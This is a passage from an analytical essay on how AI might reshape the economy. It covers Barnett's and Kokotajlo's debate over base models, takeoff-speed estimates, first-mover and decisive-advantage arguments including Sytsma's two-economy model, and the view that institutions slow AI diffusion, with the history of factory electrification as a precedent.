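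Barnett expects most important AI systems to be modified versions of one of a few base models, so a flaw in a base model could turn up throughout the economy. He thinks this danger is loosely offset because a small number of developers would be easier to control. A commenter was more worried, because the usual protection against faulty systems is to have several that fail in different ways. Suppose a bank checks payments with three systems that each miss one fraud in a hundred. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one fraud in a million. But if they share a blind spot from their base model, using three may be little better than using one.

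### Whether many copies are one system

The specialised systems in Barnett's account differ from one another, but it is less clear whether a million identical copies of a general model should count as many systems or one. Barnett had credited Drexler with correctly predicting millions of AIs, rather than one huge system that acts as a unified entity. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, disputed this in the comments. He pointed out that people who expected a single dominant AI had always assumed that it could copy itself. To him, the question was whether the copies would differ in ways that matter. Copies of ChatGPT have the same memories from training and mostly the same values, and an upgrade applies to all of them. He argued that the point of describing a system as many agents is to draw attention to possible factions and power struggles, and he thought a single human had more internal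 conflict than ChatGPT did.

Barnett replied that GPT-4 was the kind of bounded service Drexler had described. He said it did not plot with its other copies to achieve long-term goals, its values could vary with its instructions, and nobody had yet observed large groups of copies coordinating. He also argued that general workers can still divide their work, since human assistants can be highly general and human labour is still split into many jobs. Kokotajlo expected values to depend more and more on training and less on instructions. He agreed that millions of fine-tuned versions of the biggest models, owned by different companies, would somewhat resemble Drexler's forecast, but he saw this happening only with smaller models. Both were open to a bet, although Barnett conceded that "unified entity" was ambiguous.

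Whether to count identical copies as one system or many depends on what we are trying to predict. If the worry is a hidden flaw, they are close to one system, since they will probably all have it. They look more like many when we want to know how work is organised, because two law firms could use the same model on opposite sides of a lawsuit, with each copy working from its own client's documents. Barnett's cost argument works either way, because it only requires the copies to share the cost of training.

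### The distance from a few tasks to almost all

Barnett made two predictions that evidence could contradict. One is that a model that could automate almost everything humans do would need only 5 to 10 orders of magnitude more training compute than one "barely general enough to automate a few valuable tasks". If the less capable model takes 10²⁵ operations, a figure he mentioned elsewhere in the post, the more capable one would take between 10³⁰ and 10³⁵. If the gap is only five orders of magnitude, he expects a "fast takeoff" as the AI researcher Paul Christiano defines it, in which world output doubles within one year before there has been a complete four-year period in which it doubled. The prediction is hard to test because it holds algorithms constant, while in practice they keep improving.

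The obvious objection to this view is that generality grows gradually. GPT-3 was more general than GPT-2, and GPT-4 was more general than GPT-3. In the $999 billion example, by contrast, nobody can automate anything until the whole sum has been spent. Barnett accepts this objection and says it is debatable how suddenly automation would become possible.

*GATE* shows how much the example changes if generality arrives in instalments. By default, AI can automate 10% of tasks at the start, and the share then climbs to 100% over about six factors of ten in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra compute. After *k* of those six factors of ten, the automated share is

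0.1 + 0.9 × *k*/6.

Each factor of ten therefore adds 15 percentage points. After three of them, AI can automate 55% of tasks with a thousandth of the compute that full automation needs. The last factor of ten accounts for 90% of that compute but adds only the final 15 points. Developers could sell a great deal of automation long before they had a fully general system, and use the income to continue. But *GATE* assumes that automation rises this smoothly. Its simulation leaves out data and the differences between kinds of task, and *GATE* describes the evidence for how many factors of ten the rise takes as weak.

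Gradual progress can still be fast, as the blog Astral Codex Ten notes in a discussion of *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023). Davidson estimated how much more effective compute it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was four factors of ten, with anything from one to eight plausible. This is smaller than Barnett's range, as expected, because 20% is already well past "a few valuable tasks".

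A simple calculation, in which effective compute grows about threefold a year, gives eight years for the crossing. Adding more bottlenecks raises the estimate to about 12 years, and letting AI speed up research and the economy lowers it to about five. When Davidson ran the model many times with different assumptions, the median was about three years, but a tenth of the runs gave less than 0.8 years and another tenth gave more than 12.5.

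These results support rapid automation more clearly than a single general system. Davidson's endpoint could be one capable AI or many narrow ones working together, and he thinks his model fits the second reading better. The forecast also allows for a fair amount of work on each task, because "readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they made this a priority. The forecast does not include the time they would take to make it one.

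Data from Mertens and colleagues suggest a slower but still broad advance. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% to above 70%. The failure rate was halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At that pace, going from 60% success to 95% would take three halvings, or about seven to eight years.

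However, models improved at long and short tasks together. The length of tasks they could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, so ten-hour tasks were only about nine months behind one-hour tasks. If employers wait for AI to reach a certain level of reliability, slow improvement could still make a wide range of tasks worth automating at nearly the same time. The differences between fields were larger. The gap between legal and maintenance work was about two years of progress.

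### Two factors of ten behind

Barnett also argues that only a few firms can compete in the market for base models, because the fixed cost of training a leading model is so high. He predicts that a developer with a hundredth of the leader's training compute or less will have effectively no market share. Drexler's model is compatible with such concentration. One commenter recalled Drexler saying that he could easily imagine the whole collection of AI services on one floor of DeepMind's building. Barnett goes further, claiming that foundation models make highly concentrated development nearly certain.

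Barnett's prediction still leaves room for competition. If compute grows tenfold every two years, as in Davidson's simple calculation, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute is about four years behind. A rival one year behind could have many customers without contradicting the prediction.

This prediction is also in some tension with his account of compression. If acceptable translation needs far less compute than running a company, a developer well behind the leader might still have a base model good enough to make a translator. The leader would take that market only if its own model, once compressed, produced a translator that was noticeably better or cheaper. Sales figures can show whether customers care about the difference. Barnett also wrote only that a few firms would deliver the best models "at any given time", so the firms could change from one generation of models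 to the next.

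## The view that whoever builds the first general system keeps the lead

A company that sells access to a general system earns money from it, learns from how customers use it, and can use it to design a better one. A rival that arrives six months later has had less time to do these things. If these advantages build on one another, a small lead could widen until nobody could catch up. Barnett's forecast allows for the leading firms to change, but others think the same firm, or the same country, could keep the lead permanently.

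In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme version of this outcome a decisive strategic advantage. He defined it as a lead, in technology or anything else, large enough for an actor to achieve "complete world domination". The term applies whether or not the actor uses that ability.

In a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading guide to the book, Paul Christiano agreed that a very fast jump in capability could let the first builder keep the lead. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He pointed out that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 1,000 times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and that even a 10,000-fold increase would give it only a modest fraction of world output.

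### Leads measured in years and in ideas

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that the leader could gain a decisive advantage even if progress is gradual. He starts from Christiano's own forecast that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. In his view, a 30-year lead during or after the Industrial Revolution would have let one great power conquer the rest. For example, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, once navies had iron-hulled steamships. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give as much advantage as 30 years did then, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

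The leading project would also have to keep its lead. In Kokotajlo's simple model, every project can use all published ideas plus its own secret discoveries. The project with the most secrets therefore has the most ideas to use and pulls away from the second-place project, even though the rest of the world combined discovers more. He did not expect leaks and spying to speed up along with research, because people would still be doing them. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still took four years longer to build a bomb. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

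A few months later he found a serious mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 30 secret ideas and its rival gains ten ideas a year, so the rival is three years behind. If published research then speeds up until everyone gains 100 ideas a year, the rival needs less than four months to gain 30 ideas. To stay three years ahead, the leader would have to keep 300 ideas secret.

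Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The gap in seconds shrinks dramatically if most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind behind both cars, which corresponds to most new ideas being public.

The ability to take over may depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. When a commenter raised this possibility, Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". If 30 secret ideas are enough to win a war, they are still enough when a rival is four months from catching up, though their owner has less time to act. Kokotajlo withdrew the argument, but he still thought a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of an advantage. Christiano accepted that a major nation could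 pull ahead in this way but doubted that a company could.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might not need secret weapons if it could simply become much richer than everyone else. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leader in AI could do this through growth alone. For most of recent history, large economies have grown at roughly constant rates, so if two countries grow equally fast, the ratio between them stays the same. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do both cognitive and physical work. A country could then turn output into more labour, use the labour to produce more output, and grow faster and faster. In his simplest illustration, output follows

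*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is the starting output and *k* is a constant. The growth rate is then proportional to output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast.

A footnote to the essay gives the example of a country whose output is 50% larger than another's, which puts it about 14 years ahead at today's 3% growth. If both follow the same accelerating path, the leader stays 14 years ahead. But once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, which makes the leader 128 times as large. Kokotajlo's two cars illustrate the same situation, but Davidson cares about the distance between them. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* applies the same reasoning to poor countries that adopt AI late. In its central scenario, the delay leaves average incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what they would otherwise have been.

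The argument requires both a general system as defined earlier, which does only cognitive work, and machines that can build more machines. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

Trade weakens the basic argument. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading, the other three quarters could form a larger bloc and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks this is possible, because Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar increase in American output relative to everyone else's would give the US about 72%. But no country makes everything it needs, and replacing foreign suppliers such as ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print advanced chips, would be costly. A country might accept that cost if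 its economy was doubling every few months.

Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection, because followers do not have to repeat the leader's research. He also expects American AI companies to sell their services abroad, since most of the world's factories and workers are outside the US. A German manufacturer might use an American system to learn how to build better robots, but the robots would still be made in Germany. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading, which would mean banning sales its own companies wanted to make.

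### How quickly followers can copy

In the discussion below the essay, Kokotajlo disagreed about copying. He argued that if one country's progress runs at 100 times the normal speed, engineers elsewhere will still need months to take a new product apart and work out how to make it, and by then it will be obsolete. Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying as much as invention, since a copier starts with more clues.

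Kokotajlo and Davidson were imagining different followers. Kokotajlo had in mind engineers without comparable AI, while Davidson was thinking of Europeans using Chinese systems six months behind the American ones. Kokotajlo thought a six-month lag would make those systems very uncompetitive during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. Davidson found this plausible but expected the explosion to end eventually, after which followers would have AI about as good as the leader's. If that happened while factories and robots still took years to multiply, the followers might have time to recover. Whether the leader keeps its lead therefore depends heavily on how long the capability lag is and how much AI improves during it.

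Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. He imagines a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI that acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before a rival catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake it in that time, the company would have to double its capital every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. He expects a doubling time of about a year just after AGI. He later decided that he should count from the end of the intelligence explosion, when the company would have better technology. This makes the outcome more plausible, but he would still bet against it. Suppliers such as ASML might also demand a large share of the profits, because they could wait six months and work with the rival.

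Even an enormous economy might not bring political control. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, yet the US cannot dominate either country because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this, but thought a large enough technological lead might eventually let a country disable its rivals' weapons. Aschenbrenner is less cautious, predicting in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". This belief could do harm even if it is false. Frelinger and Mueller warn in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) that a race driven by expectations of a lasting first-mover advantage would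 seriously threaten American security.

### A model of two economies

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, sets aside military power and examines when an early lead grows by itself. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback keeps widening its lead until the follower can no longer restore the balance. Having this advantage does not imply that the leader wants to dominate anyone or could do so by force.

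Sytsma models two economies and tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap, *x*, is the difference in how good their AI is. The deployment gap, *z*, is the difference in how widely they use it. The hardware gap, *h*, is the difference in their capacity to run it. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means equality, 0.69 means twice as much and 4.6 means 100 times as much. The gaps change over time as follows:

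d*x*/d*t* = φ + λ₁*x* + β min(*z*, *h*)

d*z*/d*t* = ξ + ρ*x* + λ₂*z* − τ max(*z* − *h*, 0)

d*h*/d*t* = ψ + μ*y* + λ₃*h*

The terms φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's temporary head start, which fades to nothing. The three λ terms are what each gap does by itself. They are negative if the follower tends to catch up, and a λ₁ of −0.14 would halve the technology gap in about five years. The other terms connect the gaps:

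- β is learning by doing. Using AI more widely provides data and experience that improve it, but only if there is hardware to run it on.
- ρ is the extra use that better AI attracts.
- τ pulls deployment back when there is not enough hardware for it.
- μ is the extra hardware that a richer economy buys, where *y* is the income gap.

The income gap depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. If capital adjusts quickly and costs the same in both economies, and hardware is plentiful, *y* is *x* + *z*.

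### When a lead grows

The model is easiest to follow when there is plenty of hardware and the head start has ended. Only two equations then matter:

d*x*/d*t* = λ₁*x* + β*z*

d*z*/d*t* = ρ*x* + λ₂*z*

Suppose the technology gap would shrink by itself at a rate of 0.1 a year and the deployment gap at 0.3. The lead grows if β × ρ is greater than λ₁ × λ₂, which is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. In the long run both gaps grow at the rate *g*, the larger solution of

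*g*² + 0.4*g* + 0.03 − βρ = 0.

If β and ρ are both 0.2, their product is 0.04 and the lead grows at about 2.4% a year. The technology and deployment gaps then settle into a ratio of 1 to 0.618. At that ratio, a technology gap of 1 loses 0.1 a year to imitation and gains 0.2 × 0.618 = 0.124 from learning, so it grows by 0.024, or about 2.4%. The deployment gap of 0.618 loses 0.185 and gains 0.2, a net gain of about 0.015, which is also about 2.4%. If ρ is only 0.1, the product falls to 0.02 and the lead shrinks at about 2.7% a year.

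A lead can therefore grow even though each gap would close by itself, but the growth can be very slow. At 2.4% a year, a gap takes about 29 years to double, so a leader with 10% more income would be about 21% ahead by then. In the model, even this slow growth counts as a decisive economic advantage, because nothing lets the follower catch up.

Sytsma considers four cases, which differ in whether there is enough hardware and how quickly capital moves. The table gives the condition for the lead to grow when the technology gap would shrink by itself.

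| | Enough hardware | Too little hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Capital adjusts quickly | βρ > λ₁λ₂ | βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ) |
| Capital adjusts slowly | The same condition, but the income gap opens later | No equally simple condition, because past income gaps keep adding to capital |

Sytsma calls the loop between technology and deployment a development flywheel. When hardware is scarce, the loop depends on money instead, as the leader earns more, buys more hardware, uses more AI and learns more from it. Suppose β is 0.2, the technology gap shrinks at 0.1 and the hardware gap shrinks at 0.2. With μ at 0.05, βμ is 0.010, below the threshold of 0.015, so the lead fades. With μ at 0.1, βμ rises to 0.020 and the threshold falls to 0.010, so the lead grows. A hardware shortage slows the leader at first, but it can become a barrier for the follower if only the leader can afford to build the hardware it lacks.

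An intelligence explosion can happen without either loop. If λ₁ is positive, a better system speeds up its own improvement by more than imitation slows the lead's growth. The technology gap then widens on its own, regardless of deployment.

### What 4,000 simulations found

Nobody knows the right values for most of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges, with every value in a range equally likely. Sytsma did 4,000 runs of 20 years each, 500 for each combination of four head starts and two speeds of capital adjustment, and recorded whether the lead would fade or grow and whether the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. If the two start with equal incomes, reaching that ratio in 20 years takes a growth advantage of about 26 percentage points a year.

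| Head start | Capital | Lead fades | Lead grows, below 100-fold | Lead reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
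| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A longer head start hardly changes how often the lead fades, but it makes a growing lead more extreme. The runs in the middle column are much less extreme than those in the last column, and on average they leave the leader only about 30% richer after 20 years.

About half of all runs, 2,024, reach a 100-fold gap, but this isn't a 50% chance of such a gap, because the share depends mostly on how often the simulation assumes something like an intelligence explosion. Sytsma drew λ₁ from between −0.30 and 0.50, so about 2,500 runs (62.5%) have a positive value, which means that technology reinforces itself. The lead grows in all of these by construction, and 1,942 of them reach 100-fold. In the remaining 1,500 or so, the lead fades in more than half, and only 82, about 5%, reach 100-fold.

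The upper limit of 0.50 is partly a guess. Sytsma starts from an estimate that software progress doubles AI's effective computing power every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year. He assumes that automated research makes this progress four times as fast, which adds 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 to the rate. He also assumes that half of software progress matters for the quality of technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader despite imitation. This gives 4.2 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.525, which he rounds down. If only a twentieth stayed with the leader, the result would be about 0.1.

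The ranges for β and ρ also favour growing leads. Both run from 0 to 1, and Sytsma says neither has any empirical precedent. In the example with a threshold of 0.03, the product of two numbers drawn at random from that range exceeds the threshold about 86% of the time. Leads fade as often as they do largely because hardware shortages interrupt the flywheel. Of the 82 runs that reach 100-fold without self-reinforcing technology, two do so through the flywheel alone and 80 depend on reinvestment in hardware.

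In Sytsma's own summary of the report, the median time to a 100-fold gap is about ten years with self-reinforcing technology, though some runs take only three. The other route takes about 14.5 years. In January 2025, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 appeared to match American models at a fraction of the cost. Sytsma argues in the summary that it narrowed the gap in capability but not necessarily the gaps in deployment or infrastructure.

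### What the follower can do

Sytsma also tests whether a follower can stop a lead that is already large. He takes the runs in which the income gap reaches 100-fold, goes back to when the leader's income was five times the follower's, and changes the parameters from then on. "Full-stack denial" represents measures, such as export controls, that slow the leader's research and its access to hardware. "Ecosystem containment" represents measures, such as restrictions on what governments buy, that keep the leader's products out of other markets. The table shows how often each policy prevents a 100-fold gap within the 20 years.

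| Why the lead grows | Policy | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing technology | Full-stack denial | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Self-reinforcing technology | Ecosystem containment | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Other feedback | Full-stack denial | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
| Other feedback | Ecosystem containment | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |

Most of this pattern follows from the equations. In the earlier example with β and ρ at 0.2, medium containment cuts β to 0.18 and ρ to 0.16, and makes the deployment gap shrink at 0.32 instead of 0.3. The product of β and ρ falls to 0.029, below the new threshold of 0.032, so the lead starts to fade. But even strong denial lowers λ₁ by only 0.06. If λ₁ was 0.3, it falls to 0.24, and the technology gap keeps widening. Strong denial then delays the 100-fold gap by an average of 1.3 years, compared with 6.9 years when other feedback drives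 the lead.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial works about 25% of the time if it starts early. It fits the other runs less well, because there a strong policy prevents the 100-fold gap three times as often as a weak one that starts at the same time, and strong denial works about equally well across a range of early starting points. These percentages come from only about 80 runs.

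### How much depends on the assumptions

In the main model, AI can replace human labour perfectly. A leader with one unit of human labour and AI equivalent to 100 more has 101 units of effective labour. A follower with the same human labour and AI equivalent to ten more has 11, so the leader has about nine times as much. In an appendix, Sytsma instead treats human and AI labour as imperfect substitutes and concludes that a decisive advantage remains possible. He argues that feedback through deployment is weaker while people still do important work, but recovers as AI takes over that work.

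That recovery depends on AI and people being fairly good substitutes. The same formula gives a different result if they are strong complements, as they would be if some essential tasks still needed people. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which means that it is hard to replace one with the other, effective labour is

1/(1 + 1/*A*),

where *A* is the amount of AI labour. The leader with 100 has 0.99 units and the follower with ten has 0.91. Ten times as much AI now gives the leader only 9% more effective labour, and no amount of AI can raise the total above 1. Human work has become a bottleneck task, one without more of which total output cannot keep growing. A general system that does most cognitive work but little physical work might be in this position for some time.

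The model also holds its parameters constant for 20 years. This is reasonable for testing whether a small lead starts to grow, but not for predicting how large it becomes. With λ₁ at 0.5, a 10% technology lead would grow over 20 years into a ratio with more than 900 digits. Something would change before then. Research might run out of easy discoveries, or a follower far behind might find more to copy. Sytsma notes that if catching up becomes easier as the gap widens, the gap can end up very large but finite instead of growing forever. Feedback could also strengthen, for example if more advanced systems learned more from each use.

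The model represents technology transfer only as a rate at which gaps shrink. The economies do not trade AI services, and no third country can sell chips to the follower or form an alliance with it. The model also leaves out Davidson's German factory, which would give the follower access to the leader's technology through an ordinary sale. Sytsma treats imitation as happening at a given speed, whereas for Davidson the speed depends on whether companies want to sell and whether governments try to stop them. The model assumes that AI does what its operators intend, so a leader never has to slow down because its system is unsafe.

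### From countries to companies

Sytsma's model describes economies, and only some of it applies to firms. Both of its feedback loops have counterparts in an AI company, which can learn from its customers and spend its revenue on computing. The reinvestment loop could be stronger for a company. Sytsma assumes that an economy devotes at most about 10% of its output to extra AI hardware, while a company can spend all its revenue on computing and borrow to buy more.

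But a company that has fallen behind can raise money despite low revenue, from investors who think it will catch up, whereas a poor country has to build hardware largely from its own income. The company can also buy chips from the leader's suppliers and hire the leader's staff. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, lists the movement of employees among the ways that ideas spread between AI developers. He adds that copying an idea takes time and effort even when nobody keeps it secret, so its originator may have a temporary monopoly. Gaps in technology and hardware probably shrink faster between companies than between rival countries, which makes a permanent lead harder to sustain. Market shares can show whether customers stay with the first seller, but a stable share would not show which feedback caused it.

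A company does have one advantage over a country, Davidson points out, because it is usually better coordinated and so can refuse sales that would help its rivals. To get the same result, a government would have to stop many competing firms from making profitable deals.

### Where cheap specialised systems enter

Cheap specialised followers would change the model in two main ways. If a rival can distil the leader's system or otherwise reproduce its abilities, the technology gap shrinks faster. If the rival's products are cheap enough for many more people to use, the deployment gap also shrinks faster. In the example where β and ρ are both 0.2, the lead grows because their product, 0.04, is above the threshold of 0.03. If imitation raises the technology gap's rate of shrinkage from 0.1 to 0.15, the threshold rises to 0.045 and the lead fades. Raising the deployment gap's rate from 0.3 to 0.45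 has the same effect.

Customers could also stop caring about small differences in quality. Once a cheap system translates well enough, a better general system may attract few extra translation customers, which lowers ρ. If ρ falls from 0.2 to 0.14, the product falls to 0.028, just below the original threshold. Cheap systems need less computing per task, so even a follower with little hardware could deploy them widely and learn from their use.

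The leader can make cheap specialised systems too. If it sells them before anyone else does, the deployment gap widens and the leader gains more data and revenue. Low prices help followers only if they can offer them, which depends on who has access to the general system and whether its owner lets others train on its outputs.

None of this stops a lead that comes from self-reinforcing research unless the followers' systems are also good at AI research. Sytsma's model gives each economy a single level of technology, so it can't represent a follower that matches the leader at translation and customer service but is two years behind at designing new AI. Specialisation could produce such a follower, which might then serve most of the customers while the leader's research moved further ahead.

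## The view that institutions set the pace of change

Whichever company or country leads in AI, AI's customers have to change how they work before the economy changes much. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect this to take decades. A technology they call "normal" can still have large effects, and Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) puts AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. But he and Kapoor expect gradual change even if AI improves very quickly, so neither the first general system nor its cheaper successors would transform the economy within a few years.

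### From a new method to a reorganised workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into four steps, each with its own speed limits.

| Step | What happens | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop a new method, such as the language model | Computing costs, and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Developers turn the method into products | Products must work reliably, which often takes feedback from real use |
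| Adoption | People and firms decide to use the products | Users have to change their habits and learn to avoid the risks |
| Diffusion | Use spreads, and organisations, laws and norms change to suit it | Many people have to agree on the changes |

Later steps also supply information that earlier ones need, so one slow step can delay the others. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human within hours because its mistakes harmed no one. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data, but the process took over two decades. Developers could increase the driving only by a limited amount each round, because a mistake could kill someone. Suppose a developer can safely increase its cars' annual mileage tenfold each year. Going from 10,000 miles a year to 10 billion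 then takes six years, even if a general system rewrites the software overnight after each round.

This is also a reply to Barnett's argument that one general system would open almost every task to automation. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that more general methods make some applications easier to build, and that language models have made a translation program almost trivial to write. They don't think this holds for work where mistakes have serious consequences and developers can't simulate the job. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so developers may have to learn it separately in each industry, or even in each firm. Products also need code besides the model, and a social media site's recommendation system can need around a million lines of it.

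The last step is the hardest to predict. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it have become obvious. Lower prices do little to shorten this kind of delay. If a hospital needs two years to approve a system for reading scans and connect it to its records, it will take that long whether reading a scan costs $10 or ten cents.

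By July 2026 Narayanan was willing to say that, in one sense, AGI had already arrived. He thinks existing models are capable enough to transform the economy, but that the remaining obstacles will take a couple of decades to clear. He treats software engineering, where coding agents spread quickly, as an early test of this view. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job, and that the rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI did that third instantly and the rest took as long as before, engineers could do at most 1.5 times as much work. But the rest is mostly cognitive work too, and a fully general system could presumably do much of it, so the estimate is a better guide to the effect of coding assistants than to the effect of such a system.

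### Electric motors in factories

The best-known precedent is factory electrification. According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, Thomas Edison built generating stations in New York and London in 1881, and electric motors were driving factory machines about two years later. Yet in 1900 they supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put electricity's share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

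Productivity in American manufacturing also rose late. For about three decades, output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital used to produce it. From 1919 to 1929, it grew more than 5% a year faster.

Part of the delay came from the power supply. Electricity prices fell substantially only after about 1914, as utilities built large central stations and extended their networks. The utilities needed investors for this expansion, as well as political changes that let them largely escape regulation by individual towns.

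Another part was inside the factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a shaft that ran the length of the building and drove all the machines. Many owners who bought electric motors used them to turn sections of the old shafts. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order that materials moved through the factory. Devine (1983) concludes in *From Shafts to Wires* that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output from the same labour and capital. The new layout worked best in a new single-storey building, and owners had little reason to abandon an old building that was still usable.

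*Computer And Dynamo* (David, 1989) used this history to understand why computers had not yet done much for measured productivity. It recommended looking at long periods, but stressed that such transitions depend on particular circumstances. For example, the surge of the 1920s coincided with a sharp rise in wages that followed the end of mass immigration from Europe and had little to do with electricity. We therefore can't assume that the 40-year wait will apply to AI.

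More recent evidence complicates the idea that factories gained little at first. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) finds that in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, manufacturers who electrified increased their productivity and output relative to those who did not. It links the delays to power transmission and financial markets, so some owners may have been waiting for a power line or a loan rather than a better idea of how to use electricity.

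When the surge came, productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major groups of manufacturing industries. So even if institutions are slow, automation might arrive in many industries at about the same time, after years of preparation, rather than one occupation at a time. Barnett expects much the same pattern, but sooner.

Long lags were common for other technologies too. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, with shorter lags for newer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor are not convinced that AI is spreading faster than personal computers did, because the usual comparisons count users without measuring how much each person uses the technology.

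### Which delays apply to software

A company that sells AI over the internet avoids some of these delays. Most of its customers already have computers and internet connections, and it can release an improvement to all of them at once. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, but think this speeds up diffusion only slightly. In the 1990s, people who were waiting for computer prices to fall often had time to try the internet at work or at a friend's house. Someone who hears about a new AI tool today can use it immediately, but still has to learn when to trust it.

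Old equipment should also be less of an obstacle. A factory owner in 1905 had already paid for the steam engine and the building, so a new plant was worth building only if its full cost was lower than the old plant's running cost. If the old plant made chairs for $8 each in wages and coal, a new plant that made them for $9, including $3 per chair to pay for its construction, would not be worth building. An employer who considers using AI for a task that people do has less money sunk in the old method, and mostly compares the cost of AI with wages, which are a running cost.

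The need to reorganise work is almost the same for AI as it was for electricity. A firm that gives every employee a chatbot but keeps all its old meetings and approvals is like a factory that used an electric motor to turn its old shaft.

### A system that does its own integration

People had to install past technologies, learn to use them and redesign work around them. A general system could do much of this itself. It could read a firm's documents, write the software that connects it to the firm's records, test the result and teach the staff. If this takes 10,000 hours of skilled work, one engineer would need about five years, but a thousand copies of the system could do it in ten hours if the work divides perfectly. Past delays would then be a poor guide to future ones, because they partly reflect a shortage of people who could do this work.

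*Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, raises a similar possibility, that AI might adapt itself to jobs instead of making people restructure them. AI companies already spend money on integration. OpenAI, for example, sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, where they work with farmers on tools that give advice about pesticides. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that companies have to work at adoption and can't rely on capability alone. It also suggests that part of the delay comes from a shortage of skilled labour, which a general system would relieve.

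AI can also avoid the learning period by replacing workers instead of helping them. An illustrator may need years to master a new drawing program, but a magazine that buys illustrations could switch to an image generator in an afternoon. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that the dispute depends on whether AI can do everything a person can, including managing other AIs. If AI still can't do a task, developers can pay people to record themselves doing it and train the next model on the recordings. A separate essay, *AI is not normal technology*, adds that gradual early effects would not prove that AI is like earlier technologies.

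A new company could avoid reorganisation by building itself around AI from the start. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that such companies, or countries with little regulation, might outcompete more cautious ones, and mentions Uber's disregard for taxi laws. The economy could then change even if existing firms did not, because they could lose their customers to these competitors.

### What engineering hours cannot replace

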